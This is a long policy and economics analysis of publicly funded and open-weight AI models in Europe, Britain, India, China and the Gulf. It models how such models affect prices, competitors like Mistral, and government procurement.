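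OpenEuroLLM is a research consortium of universities, institutes, companies and computing centers. It has trained Prelude, a model with 9 billion parameters, and has moved on to one with 32 billion, which would be less than a tenth of EUROPA's size. The members publish their training data, code, evaluation methods and intermediate results, according to OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*.

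A 32-billion-parameter model won't take many customers from a company like Mistral. The data and tests could help Mistral, which can use a good collection of Estonian or Maltese text like anyone else. EUROPA may benefit more directly because Fraunhofer's IAIS institute belongs to both consortia. As with the published Swiss methods, the main effect is likely to be lower costs for other developers.

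SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, pays for attempts to replace the current technology. Its Next Frontier AI program started with ten teams in July 2026, three of them in Germany and the rest in Britain, France, Switzerland and Italy. The original plan was up to €25 million per team. SPRIND's *TEN TEAMS SELECTED FOR NEXT FRONTIER AI* (2026) now gives up to €26.5 million, in three stages:

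| Stage | Teams | Money for each |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | Up to €3 million |
| Second | Up to 6 | €8 million |
| Third | Up to 3 | €15.5 million |

The funding totals about €125 million, and SPRIND takes no equity in return. In autumn 2028, SPRIND will help up to three winners raise up to €1 billion each from public and private investors. It isn't promising to provide that money itself, so the program could run as planned and still produce no frontier developer.

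To qualify, a team had to propose at least a tenfold improvement in something important, such as energy use or the amount of data a model needs. SPRIND's *THE VISION* (2026) rules out incremental improvements to existing designs. One team is working on systems that keep learning from each interaction, and another trains models on the weights of other neural networks instead of text. Jano Costard, who runs SPRIND's challenges, argues that a European lab copying what the leaders did five years ago will end up five years behind.

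That is a good argument, and it applies to EUROPA. A developer with an eighth of a frontier model's computing and a familiar design will probably end up with a weaker model. A new method might close that gap, though most of the ten teams will presumably fail. SPRIND's approach also involves less duplication than South Korea's. Of the three European designs, SPRIND's is the most likely to add another competitor to the race, because a tenfold gain would give the team that achieved it good reason to push ahead and American developers good reason to respond.

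### Would EUROPA take business from Mistral?

Mistral is Europe's leading private AI developer and has the most to lose from a free European model. One hypothesis is that EUROPA will take more customers and computing time from Mistral than from the American frontier firms. This would weaken Europe's best domestic supplier, although the project is meant to make Europe less dependent on foreign ones.

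The earlier example with differentiated products shows how this could happen. Competing hosts would sell access to EUROPA at about the cost of running it, so it would be priced like a public firm's product. Suppose the market begins with Mistral and one American firm, each selling 28.6 units. Let the substitution number, γ, be 0.8 between EUROPA and Mistral, 0.2 between EUROPA and the American firm, and 0.5 between the two companies.

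| | Mistral's sales | American firm's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Before EUROPA | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| EUROPA with no handicap | 18.1 | 27.7 |
| EUROPA with a handicap of 40 | 23.9 | 28.2 |

If EUROPA is equally good, Mistral loses 37 percent of its sales to it and the American firm loses 3 percent. With a handicap of 40, Mistral still loses 16 percent and the American firm loses almost nothing. The numbers 0.8 and 0.2 are guesses, and they largely determine the result. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether EUROPA is a much closer substitute for Mistral's products than for American ones.

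There is decent evidence that it is. Mistral presents Large 4 as a foundation for sovereign AI, stresses that it trained the model on European infrastructure, and markets to banks and the public sector, much as Domyn does. Large 4's early testers included governments (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The model also covers every official EU language. Apertus replaced a Mistral model in Ticino's translation tool.

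The quality of their models gives American firms more protection. In blind comparisons published by Mistral, graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5's coding answers to Large 4's on 78 percent of the prompts. Customers who pay for Claude because of that difference are unlikely to switch to EUROPA unless it is far better than Large 4.

But Mistral has already given away the weights of a large European model, as EUROPA would. It released Large 4 on October 29, 2026, with a trillion parameters, about twice as many as Domyn plans. A bank that wants to run a European model on its own machines can download one now. Mistral has to make its money from hosting, adapting the model and supporting customers, and it could sell the same services for EUROPA.

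Customers who don't insist on a European model already had free alternatives. On one test of coding agents, Mistral's Large 4 scored 41 percent and GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 40. Mistral therefore faced price competition from open-weight models before EUROPA, which can threaten only the part of Mistral's business that depends on being European.

Even there, EUROPA needs an advantage, and its license might provide one. Franzen reported that Mistral planned to publish Large 4 under its own terms, and some of Mistral's earlier licenses restricted commercial use. If companies have to pay Mistral for uses that EUROPA allows for free, some will switch. EUROPA might also do better in small languages, given Fraunhofer's experience. Raw capability looks less promising, because Mistral's models keep improving. Large 4's score on that coding test rose from 28 to 41 percent in the three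 weeks between its preview and its release. Domyn doesn't seem to expect customers to come automatically, since Sharka says the two main obstacles are a lack of investment and persuading European companies to adopt European systems.

The hypothesis is less plausible for computing time. Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centers and has borrowed $830 million from seven banks to build another near Paris. EUROPA's allocation is on public machines, so it takes no capacity from these data centers. Scientists and small companies are the most likely to lose computing time, because EuroHPC also gives them access to its supercomputers. But a 2.5 percent loss is modest, and the new machines should more than make up for it.

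Domyn and Mistral compete for chips and loans. Stanciuc notes that lenders will now finance a GPU data center on terms that no venture fund would offer for a model, and both companies have taken advantage of this. But Domyn's 6,000 chips can hardly have affected what Mistral pays. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States, and American buyers have much more influence on price than any European contest.

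Staffing could become a bigger problem. Mistral's science team has grown from three researchers to about 300, and EUROPA needs people with the same rare skills. Public projects may also enlarge the pool of such people. Several founders in SPRIND's program used to work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Hugging Face and are now building companies in Europe. There are no comparable figures for EUROPA.

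Mistral has also received public support. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, has invested in it. When Mistral released its first model in 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer, for their resources and help, so EuroHPC supported Mistral years before it supported EUROPA. If EUROPA takes Mistral's customers, one publicly supported company will be taking them from another, and French taxpayers will bear some of the loss through Bpifrance.

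EUROPA would probably take more customers from Mistral than from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the total is likely to be small, and the claim about computing time looks wrong. Nobody can test the prediction about customers until the model exists. The best evidence would be whether, after its release, Mistral loses contracts with European governments and banks, or has to offer them better terms, more often than American suppliers do.

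Mistral's release also weakens the original case for EUROPA. The Commission wanted a European developer to build a large open model covering every official EU language, and Mistral did so first, without the prize. However, Europe has no guarantee that Mistral will keep releasing open models. Mistral could withhold its next model's weights, change the license or sell the company. A second developer with a duty to publish would offer some protection against that, but the Grand Challenge pays for only one model and one year of computing. Because models fall behind within months, that protection will soon lapse unless the Commission pays for a successor or Domyn finds it profitable to build one.

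## State investment in Britain and India

EUROPA has to give its model away in return for public computing time. Britain also gives private developers time on public supercomputers, along with capital and contracts, but lets them keep and sell what they build. India's program works through private companies too, and its government may take a share in one of them.

### Britain's Sovereign AI fund

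In April 2026 the British government launched Sovereign AI, a £500 million program that it likened to a venture capital fund "with the muscle of the state behind it". According to the government's launch announcement, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, start-ups can get investment, up to a million GPU hours each, help with winning public contracts, and visa decisions within a working day for foreign researchers. The first investment went to Callosum, whose software lets different kinds of chips work together. Six other companies, including Prima Mente and Twig Bio, got computing time. Few of the seven compete directly with OpenAI or Anthropic. Prima Mente builds models for research on brain diseases, and Twig Bio builds them for biological manufacturing.

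According to its website, Sovereign AI now has more than £600 million (about $780 million) and invests £1 million to £10 million at a time. The whole fund is less than one percent of what Anthropic raised in November. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) acknowledges that Britain can't outspend larger economies or supply every layer of AI itself. The fund instead looks for fields, such as efficient computing and medical research, where a British company could become indispensable to others.

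A larger plan followed in the second half of the year, after members of Parliament warned that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for critical technology. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* puts it at £1.1 billion, most of which, £750 million, is for a national AI supercomputer and British chips. The plan's effect on competition will depend on who gets to use this equipment. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that domestic hosting and open-weight models can give a business "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty" while foreign companies control the most capable models.

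### Lumen Sovereign

Cosine comes closest of the companies in the program to building a national model. It makes coding agents for banks, defense contractors and other customers that can't send their code to someone else's servers. Its planned model, Lumen Sovereign, would run on a customer's own machines, even without an internet connection. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* describes a model with a trillion parameters, of which 49.2 billion are active at a time. In June the company was aiming to deliver it in late 2026. It now plans to give its partners early access by then and start selling the model in the first quarter of 2027.

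Cosine will train the model on Isambard-AI, a £225 million government-funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) gives a budget of 500,000 GPU hours, equal to 57 chips running for a year, so the project takes little computing time from the scientists who share the machine. The chips are the same type as JUPITER's, and the method used for EUROPA's prize puts the budget at about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is an eighteenth of EUROPA's and less than one percent of the ceiling for most Claude models. Renting the GPU hours at $2 each would cost $1 million.

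The budget is too small to train a model like Lumen from scratch. With 49.2 billion active parameters, it covers about 2.4 trillion tokens, while Apertus was trained on 15 trillion. Cosine plans to "upcycle" an existing design by adding experts, the separate parts of a mixture-of-experts model, and then continuing its training. Developers use this method to enlarge a model that already has trained weights, but Cosine's announcement doesn't identify the starting model. That model's origin affects how British Lumen is. If the starting model is foreign, Lumen would break the rule that got Naver disqualified in South Korea.

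BAE Systems, BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) are among the companies that have agreed to help design the model. Vodafone's business division joined in July, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*. Their agreements with Cosine are memoranda of understanding about the model's uses, security and governance. Cosine doesn't mention any commitment to buy. Constantin (2026) writes in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* that the start-up is "betting they will pay". In *Building sovereign AI capability through trusted partnerships* (2026), LSEG supports the project but also argues that firms should be free to choose their technology suppliers.

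Cosine's chief executive, Alistair Pullen, said that access to Isambard "enables the project, full stop", according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. This is odd, because any of the large partners could easily pay $1 million. Perhaps Cosine couldn't rent enough chips at once in a British data center, or perhaps its partners like the idea of a British model but are reluctant to pay for one, which would be a bad sign for sales.

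Pullen also promises a much lower price than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. But Lumen, like EUROPA, will compete with a model that banks can already download, Mistral Large 4. Mistral used about 30 times as much computing to train it as Cosine has, though Cosine's head start narrows the gap. Lumen will have to be better than such models at British banking or military work, or customers will have to trust it more. Defense is the most likely market, since some defense customers may refuse any foreign model.

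### India's mission and the stake in Sarvam

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 10,000 crore rupees ($1.14 billion). According to the 2025 paper *Sovereign AI*, the mission's tools include Sarvam's language model and Bhashini, a platform that translates digital services into India's many languages.

The paper also explains why computing power alone may not get India very far. It represents a country's control over its models, M, as

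M = 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC

with a maximum of 1. Here x is direct spending on models, and a measures how well the country turns money into capacity. D and C are the country's capacities in data and computing, each between 0 and 1, and θ measures how strongly they reinforce each other. Suppose θ is 0.5. A country with a lot of computing (0.8) and little data (0.2) adds 0.08 to its control over models. A country with 0.5 of each adds 0.125, although its two capacities have the same sum. Extra GPUs are therefore worth less to an Indian developer that lacks good text in Indian languages.

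According to the paper, India has made a start in data, computing and norms but is weaker in models. It also lacks a coordinated approach to updating and monitoring models after release. Without one, the paper warns, India could end up with "sovereign inputs" but no "sovereign outcomes".

Experience with Apertus suggests that a national model does best in languages that commercial developers neglect. But unlike Romansh, several Indian languages have tens of millions of speakers, so OpenAI and Google have good reason to improve their models in those languages with or without Sarvam. Even if their models' Hindi or Tamil improved after Sarvam released a model, it would be hard to tell whether Sarvam was the cause.

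The Indian government may also become a shareholder. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, mentioned reports in July that it could take a small stake in Sarvam as a result of its public support, but doesn't report a completed deal. Kalash is more interested in the principle than the size of the stake, because the state would be asking for a share of the value that public computing helped create.

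### How stakes and free computing change a company's incentives

A small stake hardly affects what a company charges. A company that maximizes profit sets the same price no matter who receives 5 percent of it. Even if a 5 percent stake led the managers to give total surplus a 5 percent weight in their decisions, in the earlier market with three private firms the company would sell 20.4 units instead of 20, and the price would fall only from $40 to $39.80.

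The state's capital matters more than its votes, but only if private investors wouldn't have supplied the money. Sovereign AI invests alongside private investors on market terms, which keeps it from overpaying. But a company that can attract those investors might well have raised the whole sum from them, in which case the state has only replaced another investor. The fund expects to draw in private capital, but testing this would require comparing the companies it backs with similar ones it turned down.

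Free computing for training lowers a company's fixed cost, as in South Korea's contest, but not the cost of serving each customer. Cosine can't spend GPU hours on salaries or better data, so the grant favors building a bigger model over other improvements that the same money could buy. By the logic of the Indian formula, that is a bad deal for a company that is short of data.

The British government negotiated a right of first refusal on future investment in several of the companies that got free computing time, and says this lets the public capture value from the computing. Such a right normally lets the holder match another investor's offer. That offer would already include any value the computing had added to the company, so the state would pay for value it had helped create and profit only from later growth. It would recover more by taking shares in exchange for the computing, as India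 might. For example, a 5 percent stake in a company worth $200 million would cover $10 million of computing.

A stake may change the government's behavior more than the company's. Kalash warns that a state with shares in an AI company may be less willing to investigate it or enforce competition law against it. To prevent this, Kalash would put the shares in a separate public fund with limited voting rights, outside any ministry that regulates or buys AI. Britain doesn't fully separate these roles, because Sovereign AI invests in start-ups, gives them computing time and runs a purchasing program. Doubleword, a company that makes trained models cheaper to run, got computing time through Sovereign AI in April and a contract in December.

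### What the companies owe the public

Britain's clearest published conditions concern geography. The purchasing program is for companies registered in Britain that build their technology there. When Sovereign AI gave out computing time, it judged applicants on strategic relevance, technical quality, growth potential and need for computing. The launch announcement includes no requirement that recipients charge a low price, publish their models or serve any particular group. Individual agreements may contain such conditions, but the government hasn't announced any.

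Britain asks for less openness than South Korea or the EU, which both require the companies they support to publish their models. Under the purchasing program, Sovereign AI lets suppliers keep their intellectual property and encourages them to sell what they develop. This gives start-ups a stronger reason to take part, but other British developers can't build on the result. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's AI program, ai@cam, recommended something closer to the Swiss approach, with public computing linked to the development of open-source models and their use by public institutions. In November 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and a member of Cosine's coalition, published a roadmap for a medium-sized British open-weight model. Any British company could use such a model without Cosine's permission, and competing hosts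 would keep its price near the cost of running it.

The government doesn't appear to have set any safety requirements for Lumen either. In July, Cosine asked the public in *Shaping UK Sovereign AI* (2026) what safety and governance standards the model should meet. Those standards matter because part of Lumen's training is for adversarial cybersecurity testing, which uses the same skills as hacking. Once a customer runs Lumen on a network cut off from the outside, Cosine can't watch for misuse or withdraw the model. The government could have made the computing time conditional on letting Britain's AI Security Institute test the model before release. Cosine would have had little choice but to agree, since Pullen says the project depends on Isambard.

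Kalash suggests other conditions a government could attach to its support, including research access, cheap computing for universities and a duty to keep critical public services running. Such a duty would suit Lumen, because its main selling point is that nobody abroad can cut it off. A British owner could still raise the price, go bankrupt or sell the company.

### The state as customer

Governments can also support a developer by buying from it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two foreign firms can each produce any number of units at $20 each, and the market price is $46.7. A British company has a handicap of $30, which raises its cost to $50 per unit. This is above the market price, so it can't sell anything. The state then requires government offices, which make up a tenth of demand, to buy only British products.

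| | Government buys from anyone | British company sets the price | British company sells at cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price the government pays | 46.7 | 75 | 50 |
| Units the government buys | 5.3 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Government's gain | 142 | 31 | 125 |
| British company's profit | 0 | 63 | 0 |
| Price everyone else pays | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 |

The company now has sales and may make a healthy profit, but all other customers pay the same as before. The foreign firms lose a tenth of their sales and have no reason to cut prices for the rest. Britain as a whole is worse off by $48 if the company sets its own price and by $17 if the government gets it to sell at cost. A government might reasonably pay the $17 as insurance against a foreign cutoff, but the extra $31 buys no additional security.

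Public purchasing can lower prices for other customers if it helps a company become good enough to sell to them. With a handicap below about 27, the British company could enter the open market, and with no handicap it would bring the price down to $40. Government sales might then cover a training cost that had kept it out. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* uses this kind of reasoning when it argues that a company can prove a product with the government and then sell it in other markets.

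The British program is far smaller than the tenth of the market in the example. It opened in August with £100 million and now has £180 million. Most contracts are worth £1 million to £3 million and pay for research and testing, so a successful company still has to persuade a ministry to buy the finished product. It will also have to compete with foreign developers. *Cohere triples its London base to cash in on Britain's sovereign AI* (Young, 2026) reports that the Canadian developer is tripling its London office because it expects demand for sovereign AI from British companies and the government. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also sell products labeled as sovereign AI, though these often change how customers depend on the three companies without ending that dependence.

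The first two contracts, announced on December 2, did not go to developers of foundation models. Arondite, a defense technology company, got £3.1 million to help the armed forces swap AI models from different suppliers without replacing the systems underneath, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Easier swapping makes competing models closer substitutes, which pushes prices down, as in the earlier example with differentiated products.

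Doubleword received £2 million to give the government access to open-weight models on British computers. The company aims to halve the cost per unit of output, and has already tripled efficiency on Isambard-AI through software alone. Wraight (2026) reports in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* that it will also help the government use real government work to compare open models with closed ones hosted abroad on performance, cost, speed and energy use.

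Harris and Wiens wanted a public firm partly because it would show the government what production costs. Doubleword's project could provide much of that information without anyone training a new model. If a department knows that an open model can do a task for a third of the price, it is in a stronger position to negotiate a discount with OpenAI. But Doubleword makes its money by running models on its customers' own infrastructure, so it has an interest in the outcome and someone else should do the scoring.

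Any discount would go to the government first. Other customers would benefit only if the government published the results, or if OpenAI and Anthropic lowered their list prices instead of making a private deal. The two contracts, which together cost £5.1 million, seem more likely than Lumen to lead to better terms from an American developer. Doubleword's contract runs for 18 months, until about mid-2028.

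## Open-weight models from China and the Gulf

Britain's government can threaten to drop an American supplier only because good open-weight models already exist. Chinese companies make the strongest of them, and two institutes in the United Arab Emirates also release models. The Chinese models come much closer than Apertus or Korea's contestants to being rivals that American developers must consider when setting prices. But private companies make them, and the Emirates' publicly funded models have had far less effect.

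### How far the state stands behind them

Falcon comes from the Technology Innovation Institute, part of an Abu Dhabi government research council. K2 comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which the Abu Dhabi government founded and funds. This K2 is unrelated to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both developers are public in the sense that the state controls them.

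Falcon 180B topped Hugging Face's ranking of open models at its release in September 2023. But its license required companies to get the institute's permission before selling access to it, which discouraged hosts from competing. In 2025 the university built a reasoning model, K2 Think, on weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Using those weights would have broken South Korea's from-scratch rule. When Amazon (2026) compared eight open-weight models in December, it included neither Falcon nor K2.

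The Chinese developers have varying ties to the state. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University and took investment from several city-owned funds in 2025, before listing in Hong Kong. DeepSeek is an offshoot of a hedge fund. Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, raised most of its money from private investors such as Alibaba. By July 2026, Moonshot was reportedly preparing to list at a valuation of about $30 billion, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026).

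Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, says such companies can get public support through state-guided equity funds, public computing centers, and vouchers that reduce the cost of computing, data and model services. A voucher for using a model lowers what the customer pays each time, whereas help with training, as in South Korea, doesn't change the developer's price. Taboga warns against attributing low Chinese prices to subsidies alone, because outsiders can't separate the effects of public support from those of good engineering or commercial strategy. All three companies still seek profit, so they are closer to subsidized private champions than to public firms.

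### How releasing weights lowers the price

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can hold its price up by limiting supply. If it releases them under a license that allows commercial hosting, any company with enough chips can sell the same model, and the developer no longer controls the supply.

The earlier example with flat costs shows what follows. Two closed developers, each with a cost of $20 per unit, charge $46.7. An open-weight model then arrives with a handicap of $10, so a host has to spend $30 to get an equally good result. If n hosts offer the model, each sells P − 30 units and each closed developer sells P − 20. Setting total sales equal to demand gives

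P = (140 + 30n)/(n + 3)

| Companies selling the open model | Price | Sales of each closed developer | Sales of the open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 26.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 42.5 | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 36.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |
| 20 | 32.2 | 12.2 | 43.5 |
| Unlimited | 30 | 10 | 50 |

The new model lowers the price by about $4 with one seller and by more than $14 with twenty. A public firm with the same model would bring the price down to $30, so competing hosts can lower the price nearly as much as the public firm would, even if none of them aims to serve the public.

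In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted 27 companies selling inference in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, with more than 20 of them serving some of the same open models. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* finds large differences in list prices for identical models, so some companies must be earning more than others or running the models less efficiently.

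Fewer companies also host the very largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 compressed, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for it. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo costs $1 and $3, according to Paul (2026), in *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model built for “real-world work”*. Kimi uses about twice as many parameters for each token, which could explain double the price but probably not an output price more than three times as high. Moonshot's license for the earlier Kimi K3 requires large hosts to negotiate with the company, which gives it some control that it would have lost under a freer license.

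### What commercial developers charged

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compiles list prices for important models up to early 2026. The table combines some of these with later prices from Taboga and from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). All prices are in dollars per million input tokens.

| Date | Commercial model | Price | Chinese open-weight model | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
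| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 30 | | |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 | DeepSeek-V2 | 0.14 |
| July 2024 | GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | | |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | 1.10 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.55 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 75 | | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | Kimi K3 | 3 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 |

Prices were falling before China had a strong open model. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4-level performance by two-thirds in 2023. The closest match in price came in 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini at $0.15 per million input tokens, two months after DeepSeek-V2 appeared at $0.14.

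Du tests for a change in the trend and finds the strongest one in May 2024 (p = 0.005). That p-value overstates the evidence because Du searched for the date with the biggest break, which often turns up a large break by chance. After the standard correction, the result narrowly misses significance at the 5 percent level. OpenAI also released GPT-4o that month at half the price of GPT-4 Turbo, so even a real break wouldn't show which company caused it. Du adds that every major open release measurably lowers closed competitors' prices, but doesn't report a release-by-release test.

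DeepSeek R1 is a more persuasive case. Released on January 20, 2025, it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in math and science. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1. Eleven days later it released o3-mini at $1.10, 63 percent less than the $3 it had charged for its previous small reasoning model. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, so R1 didn't prompt its development, but may have affected its price. Four weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 at $75, which suggests that R1 put little pressure on the prices of top-end models. In June OpenAI cut the price of o3, a larger reasoning model, by 80 percent, which it attributed to more efficient serving.

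Kimi K3 was released in July 2026 at $3, when Anthropic was charging $5 for Opus 4.8. By October, Anthropic was selling a better model, Opus 5.5, for $4. The lower price is consistent with competitive pressure from Kimi K3, but a 20 percent fall in three months is not unusual in this market.

Falling costs explain most of the long decline in model prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) separates the causes for 2024 and 2025 by comparing open and closed models. Hosts compete to serve open models, so the prices of those models should follow costs. After subtracting the fall in hardware prices, the paper finds that open models still became about three times cheaper each year, which it attributes to better algorithms. Any faster decline among closed models would then come from shrinking profit margins. The paper finds that shrinking margins and cheaper hardware both had much smaller effects than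 better algorithms.

Du attributes almost none of the decline to hardware, but counts all the rest as productivity, including any fall in profits. Open releases may also have caused some of the algorithmic progress. Grogan (2026) points out in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that DeepSeek documented the methods that made its models cheap. Competitors could copy those methods.

Theory gives a reason to expect open models to push down some closed-model prices more than others. In the pricing model in Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, people who gain little from AI move to a cheap open model, those who gain most stay with the best closed one, and the closed developer cuts its prices for the customers in between. Prices in July 2026 fit this, when Anthropic charged $10 for its best public model, Fable 5, more than three times the price of Kimi K3. Du finds hardly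 any downward trend in flagship prices, though this is partly because the category includes only models that cost more than $5, so a flagship drops out if its price falls below that level.

### Who lost customers

In 2025, open models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones with similar test scores, according to Demirer and colleagues. Yet open models handled less than 30 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. Customers were evidently paying for more than test scores, and Taboga lists reliability, tools built around the model, and a supplier they could hold to a contract.

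Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23 percent in July, even though their own traffic nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week. OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts it at just under one percent of all inference.

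Investors seem to have expected Kimi K3 to hurt other Chinese developers most. Between July 15 and 17, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax fell 35 percent and 17 percent, while futures linked to OpenAI fell 5 percent and those linked to Anthropic fell 2 percent. Taboga doesn't claim that Kimi K3 caused all of these declines, since chip stocks were already falling and fighting between the United States and Iran had resumed. But the pattern matches the prediction for EUROPA and Mistral that a new model hurts its closest substitutes most.

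Kimi K3 may also have prompted American developers to release models sooner. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it. No company can train such a model in days, so Kimi K3 can at most have brought the release forward. Some commentators think American developers hold back finished models for such occasions, but Taboga found no public evidence that they do. None of the national projects has coincided with a similar reaction.

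### The gap in late 2026

On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Ergo was 177 days behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. Kimi scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. Ergo scored 323, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

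A lag measured this way grows each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

The gap is much wider on some tasks than on average. Amazon compared Ergo with its rivals on public tests and on tasks of Amazon's own that were kept out of Ergo's training data. Scores in the table are percentages.

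| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public coding test (DeepSWE) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Amazon's hidden coding tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| Amazon's hidden very long tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 72.6 |
| Public science tasks (Terminal-Bench Science) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 70.2 |

Kimi beats every closed model on the public coding test, but it trails the best by 27 points on the hidden coding tasks and is barely competitive on very long tasks. Amazon wants to sell Ergo, and the hidden tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, so familiarity may partly explain Ergo's lead over Kimi. It wouldn't explain why Claude is so far ahead of both. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison covering 17 tests, found a similar difference, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which developers can't prepare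 for.

Even a ten-month gap hardly matters for many purposes. Demirer and colleagues found that customers use models close to the frontier for programming but much weaker ones for translation and role-play. Open models therefore compete strongly for routine work, while Anthropic and OpenAI face much less competition for tasks that take an agent hours.

### Why companies give models away

Amazon has a commercial motive, because a free model can attract customers to its paid computing services. Ergo runs on Amazon's own chips in its cloud service. Taboga describes similar behavior in the software industry, where Microsoft and Oracle learned to make money from open-source programs they had once seen as threats. Amazon is an awkward rival for closed developers because it owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

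A developer without a cloud business has less to gain right away from openness. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) use Hugging Face data to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost. They conclude that developers are counting on later benefits, chiefly learning from what others build to improve their next model. But Jamison and Yu infer these benefits by assuming that companies choose the most profitable degree of openness, so a desire for prestige or pressure from a government would look the same in their estimate.

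*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that sets a license fee and decides how much to disclose, knowing that a rival will arrive later. Disclosure makes the developer's model easier to build on now, but it also makes the rival's model easier to adopt. Companies that build on the first model gain experience with it, which gives them a reason to stay.

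If that experience is worth little, the developer expects to lose its customers anyway, so it discloses everything and charges a high fee while it can. If the experience is worth more, the developer withholds some information to keep its customers. If it is worth a great deal, the developer charges a low fee so that customers gain experience quickly, which then lets it disclose more.

This suggests a risk in requiring openness, as South Korea and the EU do. A developer that must disclose everything may give up on keeping its customers and raise its fee immediately, which can leave society worse off. Vouchers can backfire too, because a developer that would have charged a low fee may raise it by more than the voucher is worth. Both results assume the developer can still charge for a model it has opened. If anyone may host the model without paying the developer, competing hosts will undercut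 the fee, so these risks arise mainly under restrictive licenses like Moonshot's.

### What a public model would add

A public model weaker than the best private open-weight model wouldn't lower prices. In the example with unlimited hosts, customers already pay $30 for the open model. A public model with a handicap of 20 would cost $40 for the same result, so nobody would buy it. To lower prices, a public developer would have to overtake a company that is about three months behind the frontier, but the first version of Apertus was about two years behind.

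The best reply is that private companies may stop releasing their models' weights. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but withheld those of Muse Spark when it introduced the model in April 2026. It has since released an open version, which scored less than half as much as Kimi on Amazon's hidden coding tasks. Alibaba, whose Qwen models have been among the most popular bases for other developers, offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service, according to Epoch AI's data.

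Suppose private developers stopped releasing open models, and the last open model's handicap grew by $10 a year as closed models improved. After two years its handicap would be $30, and hosts would have to charge $50, more than the $46.70 that closed developers charge without a rival. A public developer that kept its handicap at $20 would sell nothing today, but after two years it would hold the price at $40, and customers would gain $378 a year. To do this, it would have to train new models every year, including years when nobody needed them.

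Publishing the training data is a second possible contribution, and Apertus shows that some customers want it. Few private developers do this, although Nvidia has for some models.

Distrust of Chinese developers is a third reason for a public model. Chinese law can oblige companies to cooperate with state intelligence, and Australia and the Czech Republic restricted DeepSeek's products in government in 2025. Running the weights on domestic machines keeps users' prompts away from the developer, but it doesn't remove censorship or other behavior that the developer trained into the model. A government that distrusts China can now choose Ergo or Mistral Large 4 instead, so this is a good reason for a public model mainly in countries that also don't want to rely on American or European companies.

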